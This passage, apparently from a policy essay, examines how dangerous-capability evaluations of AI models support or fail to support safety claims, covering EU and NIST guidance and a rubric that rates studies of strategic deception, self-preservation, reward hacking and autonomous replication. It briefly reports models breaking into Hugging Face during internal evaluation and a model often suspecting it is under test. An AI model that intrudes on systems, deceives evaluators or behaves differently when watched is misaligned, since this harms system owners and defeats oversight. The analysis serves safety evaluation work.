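Evaluators can reduce $P(B)$ by testing for a skill that every route requires. Simple skills are the best candidates. For example, a model that can't write working code is unlikely to carry out a complex network attack by itself. But the strongest models now pass most simple tests, and they outscore the experts on several tests of virology knowledge. Developers who want to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore have to rely on harder tasks, which an attacker might not need to complete.

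Testing the whole task avoids much of the problem. In Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, any successful route counted, including ones nobody had foreseen. Evaluators can do this for hacking because they can build a realistic target, but they can't safely run a biological attack from start to finish.

### How the limits have held up

In a second paper, published in December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can establish lower bounds on capabilities, improve scientific understanding of models and give governments shared evidence to help them coordinate. They say tests could also assess the risk of misuse, with enough effort. But they argue that tests can't establish upper bounds on capabilities, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the danger from a model acting on its own.

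A model's score on an evaluation may understate what it can do. On one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Later experience supports this, since GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy after Irregular had seen no successful attacks by it on fully hardened targets. A null result can still be evidence that a model lacks a capability if the evaluators know how often their procedure detects it. Evaluators may therefore be able to estimate what a particular kind of attacker could achieve, even though they cannot put an upper bound on what the model could do with unlimited effort.

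Broad trends in capability are somewhat predictable, since METR's time horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate, but particular capabilities can still appear suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra, released about three months later, did so in every run that finished. An evaluator who tested each new OpenAI model on that network would have had no warning from an intermediate success rate.

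Barnett and Thiergart also warned that a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal use, before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a test required only before release may come too late.

Even for misuse, evaluators need an advantage over attackers, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests or the ability to train it further. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it. Barnett and Thiergart thought well-resourced attackers might not bother to develop the abilities of a model less capable than themselves, unless it let them automate attacks. That is less reassuring now that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise Zero Energy cheaply.

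### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission considers the Code adequate for this purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

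The Code requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Results have internal validity if they are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". They have external validity if people can reasonably use them "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This standard is modest, because the documentation helps a regulator see where a result might not hold outside the test but doesn't show whether the result holds there.

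Other requirements address the assumptions behind the argument from inability. Developers must try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in their own risk scenarios could. They must also match the tools and scaffolds they expect users to have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practice with these rules. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and some weapons-related results for which the model was allowed five attempts. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including those by outside evaluators, but AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

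Developers who sign also commit to proceeding only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Developers must justify this judgement in detail to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". They must update their report if new developments "materially undermine the external validity" of the evaluations. These rules resemble Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, but under them the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the public may see only a summary.

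One exemption, which relies heavily on benchmark scores, lets a developer skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. These extra conditions help but depend on what the developer can foresee. If shortcuts or memorised answers had inflated the earlier model's score, a more dangerous model could pass the comparison.

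In the United States, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges. One practice in the draft is to report "qualified claims". *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should avoid generalising beyond a benchmark's scope. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also warns that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". An evaluator who tested one wording would therefore have to say that the uncertainty interval leaves out the effect of other wordings.

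The Princeton researchers wanted stronger qualifications on claims. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They suggested that claims should state whether a person will supervise the model, because an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work but unsafe to leave unsupervised. Whether the user can check the work also matters for misuse, since a skilled attacker can correct a model's mistakes, while a beginner may not notice them.

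Nine countries and the European Union have also produced joint guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on AI 800-2 and does not cover the interpretation of results, uplift studies or most questions about agents. It advises evaluators to define beforehand what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards, and warns that automatic marking can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers uplift studies, but presents its advice as practices that "may promote" validity.

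### When tests cannot rule a capability out

Developers have sometimes responded to inconclusive tests by treating a model as if it had the dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which required stronger protection against theft and against misuse for weapons. The company had not determined that the model had reached the capability threshold for this level, but said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its standard for that rating.

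Later evidence doesn't clearly show whether these precautions were necessary. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the Active Site laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit for beginners but was too small to exclude a doubling of their success rate. Anthropic could not have known these results when it took the precautions in May 2025.

OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking when it gave GPT-6 Astra the Critical rating. Anthropic went further by declaring, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. This partly answers the concern about sudden jumps, since Anthropic didn't wait for a test to detect the capability in a current model.

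In biology, Anthropic has partly moved beyond precaution. It concluded that an earlier version of Mythos could probably help people with basic training make a known weapon, so it no longer argues that its models are incapable of posing that threat. It still makes that argument for the more serious threat of new weapons, which require rare experts. As models improve, the argument has come to depend on harder tasks, and testing these requires scarcer experts and longer trials.

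### What did the test measure?

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions that scientists ask about laboratory experiments: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Suppose treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. The treated cells may be making less of it or breaking it down faster. The measurement is sound, but it doesn't show which happened.

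A person who can't name the capital of Laos may still choose Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, an AI model's success at finding errors that researchers have inserted into a published laboratory procedure is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Batalis, who works with CSET, doesn't intend this as a criticism of evaluations. Distinguishing what a test measured from what is inferred from it helps researchers decide what to test next.

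In Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams spent 16 hours producing written plans with the model, and graders gave the plans low marks for feasibility. These scores support the claim that such teams are unlikely to write a feasible plan in that time. A claim about a team with six months, a laboratory and the chance to learn from failures needs further evidence.

### A rubric for published studies

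*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) applies similar questions systematically to 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape human control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study's construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether the test covers all the important parts of the property) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The final rating was the one the majority chose.

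A study's evidence is classed as "speculative" if it receives even one "insufficient" rating. Otherwise, a study with mostly "reasonable" ratings supports a verdict of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" for the property, depending on its findings, and one with mostly cautionary ratings supports a verdict of "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then combined the studies of each property and estimated how the verdicts would change with stricter or more lenient raters.

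| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only fitted the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
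| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

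"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. The researchers think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible. The EU's Code requires external validity for the same kind of risk, so regulators may have to accept evidence that falls well short of that requirement.

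The rubric shows the reasons for each verdict, but its rules treat successes and failures too much alike. For autonomous replication, one study found evidence that models could copy themselves, and another found that other models fell short on related tasks. The rules therefore classify the overall evidence as "speculative". Yet if the first study shows a real capability, failures by other models in other tests don't disprove it.

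A null result can go out of date quickly, as happened with situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The strongest evidence against models having it came from a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed tests in a constrained environment. Two of the study's three ratings were "reasonable", so the rubric classed its evidence as making the property "highly implausible". By late 2026, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be in a test. Recognising a possible test is only one part of situational awareness, but the older failures were a poor guide to newer models. The researchers assessed only models available up to mid-2025 and describe their findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling".

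### Should evaluations decide what happens?

There is a strong case for using evaluations in release decisions because the alternatives are often worse. Without them, a regulator would rely on general trends, theory and the developer's assurances. A successful attack on a test network is evidence that people with different views about AI can examine. Barnett and Thiergart criticise evaluations but want them to continue, and suggest that evaluation results could build support for safety rules.

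Barnett and Thiergart object to making evaluations the main basis for policy. If a developer may proceed until a test reveals danger, people who fear harm have to prove that it is possible, often without the access they would need. An inconclusive result then favours release. Barnett and Thiergart prefer a rule that requires the developer to justify its claim of safety, so that an inconclusive result favours restraint. They also expect commercial and political pressure to weaken this rule. When a test reveals danger, a company may argue that the science is too immature to justify stopping, even though it relied on the same science when the results were reassuring.

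The objection to their rule is that it could block nearly every advanced model, since they acknowledge that nobody knows how to justify some of the assumptions about models acting on their own. They accept this consequence, but a government that doesn't share their view of the danger may not. Restrictions also deny useful models to people, including those who would use them for medicine or to defend computer networks.

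How much evidence of inability a regulator should demand depends partly on what it would require of the developer without that evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause harm 1,000 times as large as the cost of adding effective ones. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.1 per cent. If that probability was 10 per cent before testing, a null result would have to cut the odds of danger about 110-fold to make safeguards unnecessary. If stopping development cost a fifth as much as the harm, it would be worthwhile only above 20 per cent, so after an inconclusive test, safeguards would be justified but a halt would not. Someone who thinks the possible harm is human extinction would put both thresholds far lower.
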